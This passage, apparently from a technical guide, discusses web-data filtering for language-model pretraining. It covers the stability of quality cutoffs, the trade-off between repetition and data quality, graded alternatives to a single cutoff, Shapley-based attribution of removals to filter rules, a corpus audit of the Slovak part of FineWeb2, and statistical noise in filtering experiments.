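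3. **Measure how many documents change, as well as how many remain.** Divide the number of documents in both kept sets by the number in the original one. In the *Edu-QuRating* example, this would give 61% if the scores were independent, even though retention barely moved.
4. **Repeat the comparison within each language, subject and register.** A cutoff that is stable for the whole pool can still remove most of a small group.
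5. **Retrain the classifier on a new sample of its reference examples.** Apply the same retention rate and measure the overlap again. If retraining changes 30% of the kept set, fine adjustments to the threshold have little meaning.
6. **Read documents from just above and just below the cutoff.** If a reader can't tell the two samples apart, the exact position of the threshold is probably arbitrary.

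If the kept set changes a lot, the developer can train small models at the chosen cutoff and at one cutoff on either side, with at least three random seeds for each. When the differences between cutoffs are no larger than those between seeds, the benchmark scores don't show which cutoff is best. The developer can then choose for other reasons, such as keeping more text from a rare language. If one cutoff scores far above both of its neighbours, the developer should repeat the run before relying on the result.

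## How strict should the cutoffs be?

A stricter cutoff raises the average score of the kept set but leaves less distinct text, so a training run of a given length has to repeat that text more often:

passes = training tokens / (pool tokens × share of tokens kept)

Suppose a developer has a pool of 10 trillion tokens and plans to train on 5 trillion. Keeping half the pool means one pass through the kept text, and keeping a tenth means five passes. The best cutoff depends on whether a model improves more from repeated passes over good text or from a first pass over worse text.

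### Why repetition loses value

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, studied this with models that learn to match images with captions. They start from a common formula for a model's error y after n training examples:

y = a × nᵇ + d

Here a and d are positive constants and b is negative. Better data has a b further below zero, which makes the error fall faster. Goyal and colleagues then assume that repetition weakens b. After k repeats it becomes

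b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

where τ, the half-life, is the number of repeats that halves it.

As a simplified example, suppose a pool has five equal tiers, from A (best) to E, and the first pass through each improves a model by 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 units respectively. The value of another pass through a tier halves with every two repeats, so the third pass through A is worth 4 units, the same as the first pass through B. The table shows the best number of passes through each tier for training runs of different lengths.

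| Total passes available | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | | |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | | | |
| 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 | | |
| 16 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | |
| 25 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

A short training run should use only the best text, while a long one should use every tier, though not equally often. This assumes that even the worst tier improves the model; a tier that makes it worse should be left out of runs of any length.

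Goyal and colleagues found this pattern in a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. A popular filter, which keeps the 10% of pairs whose captions best match their images, raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5% when training ran for 128 million examples, counting repeats. Beyond about 450 million examples, or 35 passes through the filtered pairs, training on the unfiltered pool worked better. When they compared several cutoffs on a similar score, keeping the top 10% to 20% worked best in the shortest runs and keeping 40% worked worst. This order reversed in the longest runs.

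The number of passes doesn't transfer to text. Image-caption models often train for 30 to 40 passes over their data, while language models rarely train for more than three or four. A 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeating text brings diminishing returns after about four passes.

### Strict cutoffs in Chinese, French and German

Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) tested cutoffs on the Chinese, French and German parts of FineWeb2 in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*. They used one classifier type based on embeddings and another based on short runs of words. They trained each on a small reference set of exam questions, instructions and chats, and on a larger set that added machine-generated examples. They then trained 1-billion-parameter language models on 70 and 119 billion tokens. The table gives each selection's average rank across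 benchmarks, where lower is better.

| Classifier and reference set | Top 10% of documents | Top 15% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, larger set | 8.85 | 9.44 | 11.97 |
| Embeddings, smaller set | 11.95 | 11.70 | 11.37 |
| Word runs, larger set | 13.92 | 16.27 | 16.51 |
| Word runs, smaller set | 14.74 | 14.62 | 15.62 |

FineWeb2 without a classifier had an average rank of 18.55, worse than every selection in the table. The strictest cutoff was best with the larger reference set, but the cutoff made little difference with the smaller one. The choice of classifier generally mattered more than the cutoff.

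These experiments hardly tested repetition. The top 10% contains about 70 billion tokens, so the longer run made only about 1.7 passes through it. The results show that a developer can discard 90% of the documents when the remaining text is enough for the planned run. Arabic and Danish have less text, so Messmer and colleagues kept 56% and 65% of their documents to reach a similar number of tokens, and the improvement was smaller.

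Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) tested repetition directly in *Repetition over Diversity*. They scored about 500 million German documents from FineWeb2 for coherence, information value and educational quality. Their strictest selection kept only documents that passed the cutoffs on all three scores, about 5% of the total. They trained 350-million-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, repeating the smaller datasets as needed, and measured average accuracy on six benchmarks.

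| Training text | Distinct tokens | Passes | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 100 billion | 1 | 34.35 |
| Coherent | 100 billion | 1 | 36.48 |
| Informative | 65 billion | 1.5 | 38.04 |
| Educational | 33 billion | 3.0 | 38.62 |
| All three | 28 billion | 3.6 | 39.24 |
| Strict selection from another project | 21 billion | 4.8 | 33.14 |

The strictest of the paper's own selections did best, beating random documents by 5.14 points with 1-billion-parameter models. It beat text that was merely coherent by less, 2.8 points with the 350-million-parameter model. Doubling the training run to 200 billion tokens, or 7.2 passes over the data, added 0.9 points for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger one, so repetition still helped well beyond four passes.

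The last row of the table shows that a small dataset isn't necessarily a good one. Aynetdinov and colleagues blame the weaker models that the other project used to judge its documents. Document length may also have contributed, since the documents in that selection average about 300 tokens, compared with 1,150 in the pass-all selection.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Each dataset had its own tokenizer, and the one trained on the strictest selection split the benchmark questions into about 12% fewer tokens than the one trained on random documents, so part of the difference may come from the tokenizers rather than the text. Even the longest run on random documents covered only about half of the full German pool of roughly 390 billion tokens, so the study can't show what happens when a developer has enough compute to use the whole pool several times.

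### When unfiltered text wins

Mohri and colleagues studied that situation. They took random samples of Common Crawl, from 670 million to 10 billion tokens, and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. For each dataset, they varied model size and training length to find the lowest achievable loss, regardless of compute. Their main measure was average loss on three sets of English text.

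On the smallest sample, they compared the unfiltered text with the five filtered versions, which ranged from an English filter alone to the full DCLM pipeline. The 15-million-parameter model did better when trained on the English, repetition, stop-word and full heuristic versions than on the unfiltered text, even after 100 billion tokens of training. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions, and larger models reached that point sooner.

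The full pipeline leaves only about 14 million tokens of this sample, so it may have done worse simply because a model quickly memorises so little text. Mohri and colleagues tested this by giving it 100 million tokens instead, and the unfiltered sample still did better.

On larger samples, they compared the unfiltered text only with the text that passed the heuristic filters. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text overtook one trained on filtered text after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion, and ten through 10 billion. A sample 15 times as large therefore needed about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes, while an 80-million-parameter model trained on the largest unfiltered sample never overtook the same-sized model trained on filtered text.

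Mohri and colleagues also added documents with their words in random order to the training data. These documents hurt small models, but at 330 million parameters, adding them in amounts up to several times the size of the original sample eventually improved the loss. This makes some sense, because a scrambled page about France still tends to mention Paris. They suggest that a large model can keep what it learns from good and bad text separate, while a small one has to use the same parameters for both.

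False statements are a different problem, since a model that often reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn the wrong answer. For a question with one right answer, Mohri and colleagues derive the reduction in loss from filtering:

improvement = −log(p + (1 − p) × F/T)

Here p is the share of relevant text that supports the right answer, T is the share of that right text the filter keeps, and F is the share of wrong text it keeps. If 90% of the relevant text is right, a filter that keeps 10% of the right text and 5% of the wrong text improves the loss by 0.05. If only half the relevant text is right, the same filter improves the loss by 0.29. A filter that keeps a larger share of wrong text than right text makes the loss worse.

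In a small check of four subjects, including astronomy and medical genetics, Mohri and colleagues found at least ten times as many documents supporting the answers to exam questions as contradicting them. A filter would therefore have little to correct in these subjects, though others may contain many more errors.

### The estimate for the whole crawl

Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for the whole crawl of about 240 trillion tokens, training on unfiltered text would start to work better than training on heuristically filtered text at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs. They reached this estimate in two ways, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four passes through the crawl.

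The agreement between the two methods is less reassuring than it looks, because they imply very different models. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. At 10³⁰ operations, four passes imply a model with about 170 trillion parameters, while 600 tokens per parameter implies about 17 trillion parameters and some 40 passes. The largest sample in the experiments was also 24,000 times smaller than the crawl. The estimate is therefore better evidence that the crossover is far off than of its exact location.

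The experiments also don't test much of what filters are for. Loss on ordinary text doesn't show whether a model produces abuse or gives dangerous instructions, whether a page exposes someone's private details, or whether the developer may lawfully use it. Mohri and colleagues also ran a few benchmarks, which showed roughly the same trends with much more noise. They didn't test mixture-of-experts models or post-training, and their crawl predates 2023, so it contains little AI-written text. They still expect filtering to matter when compute is limited.

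### Where the studies conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from asking different questions.

| Study | How much text repeats | Main measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messmer and colleagues | Very little | Benchmarks | Top 10% is competitive |
| Aynetdinov and colleagues | Only the filtered text | Benchmarks | Strictest selection wins |
| *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* | None | Benchmarks | Best cutoff shows no clear trend with compute |
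| Goyal and colleagues | Filtered and unfiltered data | Benchmarks | Best cutoff loosens as compute grows |
| Mohri and colleagues | Filtered and unfiltered text | Loss | Unfiltered text eventually wins |

The German result is compatible with Mohri and colleagues' results. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed ten passes through a 10-billion-token sample before unfiltered text worked better than filtered text. The German pool is 39 times as large, so it would presumably take more passes, and no German run on random documents completed even one.

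*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* is also compatible with Goyal and colleagues. It left enough text at every cutoff to avoid repetition, so if repetition makes strict cutoffs worse in long runs, we would expect no clear trend here. But it disagrees with Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), who concluded that the best cutoff changes with scale, and suggests that their conclusion depends on extrapolating beyond their experiments.

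The studies disagree more about model size. Mohri and colleagues found that larger models need less training before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. Similarly, the *Beam Model Technical Report* found that the best share of English web text to keep rose from 15% at the smallest scale to 30% at the largest. But in the German study, the strict selection's lead over random documents grew slightly, from 4.89 to 5.14 points, when the model grew from 350 million to 1 billion parameters. That change is too small to settle the question, and all the German runs used far less text than the pool contained.

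Studies could also reach opposite conclusions about the same models if they use different measures. As described earlier, strict selection can improve a model's answers to science questions while making it worse at predicting ordinary text. A developer who cares about exam questions may therefore want a stricter cutoff than one who cares about loss on ordinary text. An experiment could test this by training large models for several passes through a whole pool and comparing both measures, but none of these studies did so at the scale of a production run.

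### Testing cutoffs without favouring strict ones

Small experiments can make strict cutoffs look better than they are. Suppose the final run will use 10 trillion tokens and a strict filter leaves 2.5 trillion, so the model will train on each token four times. A test run of 100 billion tokens drawn from the same filtered set would hardly repeat anything, so it would show the benefit of better text but not the harm from repetition.

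Beam's developers avoid this by shrinking the data along with the test. In this example, they would train the small model on a 25-billion-token sample of the filtered text, which gives the same four passes. A looser filter that leaves 5 trillion tokens would get a 50-billion-token sample and two passes. Sampling doesn't remove the effect of model size, so repeating the test at several sizes is still worthwhile. Because Beam's best cutoff loosened with scale and the final run was much longer than any of the tests, the developers kept 45% of the web text instead of the 30% that did best in the largest tests.

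### Alternatives to a single cutoff

A single cutoff treats all kept documents alike and gives the rest no chance. Several methods make the change more gradual.

**Sampling by score** replaces the cutoff with a probability, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. If the chance of keeping a page rises steadily from 0 at a score of 2.5 to 1 at 3.5, a page that scores 2.9 has a 40% chance of being kept and one that scores 3.1 has a 60% chance. A small scoring error then changes the odds slightly instead of deciding whether the page is kept, but some good pages just above the old cutoff drop out by chance.

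**A repeat-rate curve** sets how many times each quality tier appears in training. In the five-tier example, the best schedule for nine passes is worth 33.3 units. The best single cutoff, which repeats A and B equally, is worth 32.2, and using all five tiers equally is worth 24.3. Most of the gain over equal use therefore comes from choosing a sensible cutoff.

Experiments on language models also favour curves. *Olmo 3* compared this kind of sampling with a flat filter, which repeats all the kept text equally, and the curve did better at every repetition level tested. Beam's developers tried several curves on their kept web text. The best one repeated the top text about twice, with an average of 1.5 passes, and reached the same loss as uniform sampling with roughly 10% less compute. They treat differences of up to 5% as noise. Both curves still end in a cutoff, but text just above it appears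 less often than better text, so a slightly misplaced cutoff matters less.

**Rising cutoffs** are looser early in training and stricter later. In *IMU-1*, Grigorev (2026) trained a 430-million-parameter model in three stages. Web pages from one source had to score above 2.75 for educational value in the first stage and above 3.2 in the second, which cut the text available from that source from 27 billion tokens to 5.1 billion. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) similarly describes a late training stage in which web text had to rank in the top 7% by one classifier and score at least 2 on another.

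Average benchmark accuracy in *IMU-1* rose from 46% after the first stage to 52% after the second and 56% after the third. Grigorev also changed the learning rate and added other kinds of data, so the gain can't all be attributed to the stricter cutoffs. The German study is a cleaner test. Its model reached 37.6% when trained on 50 billion tokens of random text and then 50 billion from the strictest selection, compared with 39.2% when trained on the strictest selection throughout. Doubling the amount of training narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Starting with loosely filtered text seems useful mainly when there is too little strictly filtered text for the whole run.

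**Quality labels** let a developer keep every example and tell the model how good each one is. After training, the developer asks for the highest-quality output. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (Yan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three robot-control models. The team scored 5,000 human demonstrations by how steadily the robot made progress, then added a label from 1 to 5 to each demonstration's instruction.

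With the best type of label, success rates rose from 57.4% to 58.0% on one model, from 5.1% to 8.8% on a second and from 25.8% to 27.8% on a third. Only the second model's gain is clearly larger than chance would produce in 1,200 trials. On the third model, keeping only the best half of the data worked better than labels in all four comparisons. The study shows that the method can work, but provides little evidence on whether it would suit web text.

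The table shows how each method would treat two pages on either side of an old cutoff of 3.

| Method | Page scoring 2.9 | Page scoring 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single cutoff | Never appears | Appears in every pass |
| Sampling by score | 40% chance of appearing | 60% chance of appearing |
| Repeat-rate curve | Same number of passes as the other page, or slightly fewer | Same number, or slightly more |
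| Rising cutoffs, as in *IMU-1* | Available only in the first stage | Available only in the first stage |
| Quality labels | Always appears, perhaps with a lower label | Always appears, perhaps with a higher label |

None of these methods should replace the hard vetoes for serious defects, such as exposed medical records.

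## Which rule caused a change in the corpus?

Suppose a crawl contains 100 forum pages. Rule A rejects 40 of them and rule B rejects 40, including 30 that rule A also rejects, so together they remove 50. A developer who asks how much of this loss each rule caused can get four different answers.

| Method | Rule A | Rule B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count in pipeline order, A first | 40 | 10 | How many pages did each rule remove in this run? |
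| Test each rule alone | 40 | 40 | How many would it remove if it were the only rule? |
| Leave each rule out | 10 | 10 | How many pages would come back without it? |
| Shapley value | 25 | 25 | What is its fair share of the total loss? |

Whichever rule runs first gets credit for the pages that both rules catch, so the first row's figures would swap if B ran first. Testing each rule alone counts those pages twice, so the results add up to 80.

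A leave-one-out test is the right way to decide whether to drop a single rule, but it can't be used to predict the effect of dropping several. If the test gives two rules a score of 10 pages each, a developer might expect to recover 20 pages by dropping both, but would recover all 50, because both rules rejected the other 30. If three rules all rejected exactly the same pages, each would score zero, because the other two would still reject those pages.

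The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among players in a game, averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(earlier rules and i) − v(earlier rules)]

Here v is the number of pages that a set of rules removes. Rule A removes 40 pages if it runs first and 10 if it runs second, so its average is 25. These averages always add up to the total number of pages removed, so they suit a summary of the whole pipeline. But dropping rule A would not bring back 25 pages, so the averages are a poor guide to which rule to drop.

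If the rules are fixed hard vetoes, a faster method is to split the credit for each removed page equally among the rules that reject it. This works because, in a random order, each of those rules is equally likely to be applied first. Rule A gets full credit for the 10 pages that only it rejects and half credit for the 30 shared ones, which again gives 25. The method takes one pass through the data, however many rules there are.

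### Counts and shares

Developers often want to explain a change in a group's share of the corpus rather than the number of pages it lost. That share also depends on how many other pages the rules reject. Suppose the pool also contains 900 other pages, of which A rejects 100 and B rejects 500, including 50 that both reject.

| Rules applied | Forum pages left | All pages left | Forum share |
|---|---|---|---|
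| None | 100 | 1,000 | 10.0% |
| A only | 60 | 860 | 7.0% |
| B only | 60 | 460 | 13.0% |
| Both | 50 | 400 | 12.5% |

Rules A and B remove the same number of forum pages, but by their Shapley values, A lowers the forum share by 1.8 points and B raises it by 4.3, which gives the total rise of 2.5 points. The shortcut doesn't work here because the effect of removing a forum page depends on how many other pages remain.

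### Estimating the effects at scale

An ordinary cascade destroys the evidence needed for these calculations. Once a page fails one rule, the pipeline deletes it and never learns whether later rules would also have rejected it. To trace causes, a developer can:

1. **Save every rule's score before deleting anything.** Scoring the whole crawl with slow classifiers may take too much compute, but scoring a sample won't.
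2. **Draw a stratified sample.** This means taking a set number of pages from each part of the pool, such as each crawl and type of website, so that small parts are well represented. Each page then counts in proportion to the number of pages it stands for.
3. **Label the sample by topic, register or source.** A developer could use WebOrganizer's topic and format labels, for example.
4. **Recalculate the kept set for each combination of rules.** The developer can then compare the number and share of pages from each group.

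A sample of 1,000 forum pages is enough to estimate a removal rate of 40% to within about 3 percentage points, if the pages have equal weights. Labelling a sample of this size also takes little compute. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025) describes a half-billion-parameter model that labelled 23.6 billion documents in about 90,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a million pages would take about four GPU-hours.

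Exact Shapley values for shares require results for every combination of rules. With n rules there are 2ⁿ combinations, or 1,024 for 10 rules and about a million for 20. The developer can instead draw random orders and average each rule's effect over them. This takes about n calculations per order, so 1,000 orders of 20 rules take about 20,000 calculations. The standard error is the standard deviation of a rule's effect across orders, divided by the square root of the number of orders. Rule A removes 40 forum pages in half the orders and 10 in the other half, so its effect has a standard deviation of 15 pages, and 100 random orders would give a standard error of 1.5 pages.

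Percentile cutoffs and line edits affect one another and the other rules, so the developer has to rerun them for each combination. Deduplication removes very little from a small random sample. Penedo and colleagues simulated a collection of 20 trillion tokens in which every document appeared 100 times, and almost every document in a random sample of 1 billion tokens looked unique. A developer should therefore find the duplicates in the full pool and then sample whole groups of copies.

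### What developers publish

*FLUX* reports what each filter removed, in pipeline order, from 425 billion tokens of a 2025 crawl. The table leaves out the web-address filters, which removed very little.

| Step | Tokens removed (billions) | Share of input |
|---|---|---|
| Language identification | 344.0 | 81.0% |
| MassiveText quality rules | 5.8 | 1.4% |
| Character-ratio rules | 0.4 | 0.1% |
| MassiveText repetition rules | 19.4 | 4.6% |
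| Stop-word, bracket and length rules | 3.8 | 0.9% |
| Deletion of individual lines | 1.4 | 0.3% |
| Rejection of pages that lost over 5% of their words | 3.0 | 0.7% |

These figures are enough to answer only the first of the four questions. The repetition rules removed 4.6% of the input, but that was between a quarter and a third of the text that reached them. The counts for individual quality rules also depend on the order of the rules, because the pipeline stops checking a page once it fails one. For example, a 30-word page without any common English words may be counted only as too short.

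The last two rows show how one rule can cause another to reject pages. The pipeline rejects pages in the last step only because line deletion removed too many of their words. Turning off line deletion would therefore restore about 4.3 billion tokens, three times the amount the table lists for it.

The removals and the kept text should add up to the input, but they total about 97.8% of it. Only language identification and the repetition rules removed more than the missing 9.4 billion tokens. Checking this sum is an easy way to find an unrecorded step.

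Other developers publish the scores and leave the filtering to users. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes RedPajama-V2, a collection of 113 billion documents in five languages. Each document in a subset of about 50 trillion tokens comes with 46 quality signals. These cover the rules behind C4, MassiveText and RefinedWeb, so a user can approximate any of those filters, change one threshold and see which documents enter or leave. eBay used the signals to build its own filtered version of the collection, as described in *LiLiuM* (2024), its paper on a family of language models.

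The subset is about the same size as the part of RedPajama-V2 that scored better for similarity to Wikipedia. If it is the same part, users can't see what the other rules would do to the remaining 80 billion documents. Any study of the signals would then start from pages already filtered for similarity to Wikipedia.

*ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* provides labels for topic, page type, difficulty and quality. Users can combine these labels in a database query to measure which groups a new rule would affect. The collection is already deduplicated, however, so it can't show what deduplication removed.

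### When the crawl changes instead of the rules

Sometimes no rule caused the change. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, audited the 26.5 million documents in the Slovak part of FineWeb2. They gave a language model read-only search tools and let it read up to 300 documents per run. For each problem it found, the model had to write a database query that selected the affected documents. A native speaker then judged samples of those documents without knowing which query had selected them.

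The largest problem was a network of machine-generated pages that made up 5.3% of the documents and 12.3% of the words. The native speaker judged 74% of a small sample of its pages defective, compared with 8% of a random sample of the corpus. The network made up 0.7% of the older crawls and 15.9% of the eight newest, with a peak of 38.7% in one crawl from 2023. A developer who looked for a recently changed rule would not find the cause of this increase.

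Running the old and new rules on both the old and new crawls separates the effect of the rules from the effect of the crawl. Suppose the forum share of a corpus falls from 6% to 3% between releases. The new rules cut it to 5% on the old crawl, and the old rules leave it at 3.5% on the new crawl. The rules account for 1 percentage point of the fall if they change before the crawl, and 0.5 points if they change after it. The average of the two, 0.75 points, is the rules' Shapley value. The other 2.25 points come from the crawl.

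Tightening the existing filters would have made the Slovak problem worse. When Šuppa and colleagues applied stricter thresholds for language confidence and duplication, 86.6% of the network's pages passed, compared with 52.0% of the other documents. This would have raised the network's share from 5.3% to about 8.6%.

Each query can serve as a filter or as a test for future releases. By default, a test fails if the affected share exceeds 1.2 times its original level. The queries use saved scores and web addresses instead of the text, so all seven run in under a second. Five of the seven couldn't run on the original FineWeb2 release, which has fewer saved scores.

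Removing everything the seven queries select cuts 6.1% of the documents and 16.3% of the words. One of the queries selects 3.2% of the words, but the native speaker found only 1 defective page out of 14 in its group, so a developer should leave that query out. The removal also raises the share of documents with a language score above 1, a harmless numerical quirk, from 40.4% to 41.5%. No document's score changes, and the share rises because the removed pages had the quirk less often.

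One person judged all the samples in the audit, with 12 to 21 pages per query, and the audit did not measure how many defective pages the queries miss or whether removing the pages improves a model. A simpler method, in which the same model just read the 300 documents with the lowest language scores, produced four queries that passed the human check, compared with two or three in each run with search tools, at less than half the cost.

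### Why the kept set can't reveal the cause

Looking only at the documents that survived can suggest relationships that don't exist in the pool, an effect called Berkson's paradox. Suppose accuracy and clarity are unrelated in the pool, and a developer keeps the documents with the highest sums of the two scores. A document with low clarity gets in only if its accuracy is high, and vice versa, so the two scores are negatively correlated among the kept documents.

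If the scores follow independent bell curves and have equal weights, their correlation in the kept set is

(u − 1) / (u + 1)

where u is the variance of the sum among the kept documents, divided by its variance in the pool. Keeping the top half gives a correlation of −0.47, and keeping the top 10% gives −0.71. A developer might conclude from this that accurate pages tend to be badly written, or that the clarity score penalises accuracy, when the selection rule created the whole pattern.

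The pass-any rule has a similar effect, because a kept page that fails one test must have passed another. Separate fixed vetoes don't cause this problem if the scores are independent in the pool, but they can hide a rule's uneven effect on different groups. If a clarity veto removes 60% of forum pages and 10% of news articles, every surviving page from both groups has a passing score, so comparing the survivors' clarity scores could suggest that the veto affected both groups equally.

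This is why, for example, the correlations between Dolma's filters had to include pages that the filters rejected. A developer who has kept only the final corpus needs to rerun the rules on the original crawl.

### From the corpus to the model

A rule's effect on a model can't be inferred from its effect on the corpus alone. Xu and colleagues point out that the value of training data depends on the text, the goal, the model and how far training has progressed. A rule that removes 10,000 recipes may make a model worse at cooking questions or have no measurable effect, and finding out requires training models with and without the rule.

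Penedo and colleagues did this for C4's rules on a 2019 crawl, using HellaSwag as the main test.

| Rules applied | Tokens removed | Effect on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Reject pages with curly brackets | 2.8% | Small gain |
| Word-length rule | 4.3% | Small gain |
| Remove lines without closing punctuation | About 30% | Largest gain from a single rule |
| All except the punctuation rule | About 7% | Larger gain than the punctuation rule alone |

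The team did not train separate models for three other rules, each of which removed less than 0.5% of tokens. All the rules together matched C4's score, but the team dropped the punctuation rule because it removed so much text. Testing only single rules would have made the punctuation rule look like the most valuable one to keep. Leaving it out showed that the other rules together could achieve more while removing much less text.

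Rules can also appear to work differently in different pipelines. Weber and colleagues trained models with 468 million parameters to compare two parts of MassiveText's rules, one for repetition and one for whether a page looks like natural language. On a single crawl, the repetition rules did slightly better, averaging 37.5% accuracy against 37.2%. On nine crawls, with C4's rules and a classifier added to both versions, the natural-language rules scored higher, at 36.7% against 35.9%. They conclude that the natural-language rules work better, but the first comparison gives little support for this.

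When an experiment changes several things at once, it can be hard to tell which one caused the result. In *FLUX*, the final version of the filters dropped the C4 word list and added six rules for deleting lines. The text left after deduplication rose from 21.0 to 27.2 billion tokens, and the average benchmark score rose from 44.7% to 45.5%. Dropping the word list must explain the extra text, since the new rules could only delete more. The higher score could come from either change. Training two more models, each with only one of the changes, would help to separate their effects.

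### Noise in small experiments

The *FLUX* comparison used one training run per version, so a gain of 0.8 points could be partly luck. Penedo and colleagues trained two models on each version of the data, each with a different random sample and different starting parameters, and averaged their scores. They also chose benchmarks on which repeated runs gave similar results.

Even so, their tests of 16 new filter settings show how hard it is to rank rules. Average accuracy ranged only from 42.03% to 42.93%. The highest and lowest scores came from two versions of the same rule, which dropped half of the pages with short lines. One defined short as under 56 characters on average and removed 3.2% of the tokens, while the other used 40 characters and removed 1.5%. Such a small difference in the data probably didn't cause the full 0.9-point gap.

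Trying many filters also makes a false positive more likely. If 16 filters have no effect and a developer tests each one separately at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 56% chance that at least one will appear to work. Penedo and colleagues reduced this risk by retesting their three chosen filters together, and the combination raised the average score by about 1 point.

Suppose repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, roughly as in the repeats described earlier. With two runs per version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.4 points, so an effect of 0.2 points would be indistinguishable from noise. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take 32 runs per version.

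Most developers therefore can't compute exact Shapley values for a model's score. With 10 rules and two runs per combination, they would have to train 2,048 models. Penedo and colleagues trained just over 70 models for the whole FineWeb project, using about 80,000 GPU-hours.

A factorial design measures each rule's effect more precisely than leaving out one rule at a time, with about the same number of runs. The developer switches several rules on and off in each run, so that every rule is on in half the runs and each pair of rules appears in all four on/off combinations equally often. Every run then helps to measure every rule. With 10 rules and 32 runs, each effect is a comparison of 16 runs with the other 16 and has a standard error of about 0.14 points. Leaving out one rule at a time, with three runs per version, takes 33 runs and gives a standard error of about 0.33 points.

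The design estimates each rule's average effect across many combinations of the others, so the estimate can be misleading if some rules work only together. Before dropping a rule, the developer should compare the full pipeline with and without it, using several new runs of each and the same number of training tokens in every run.
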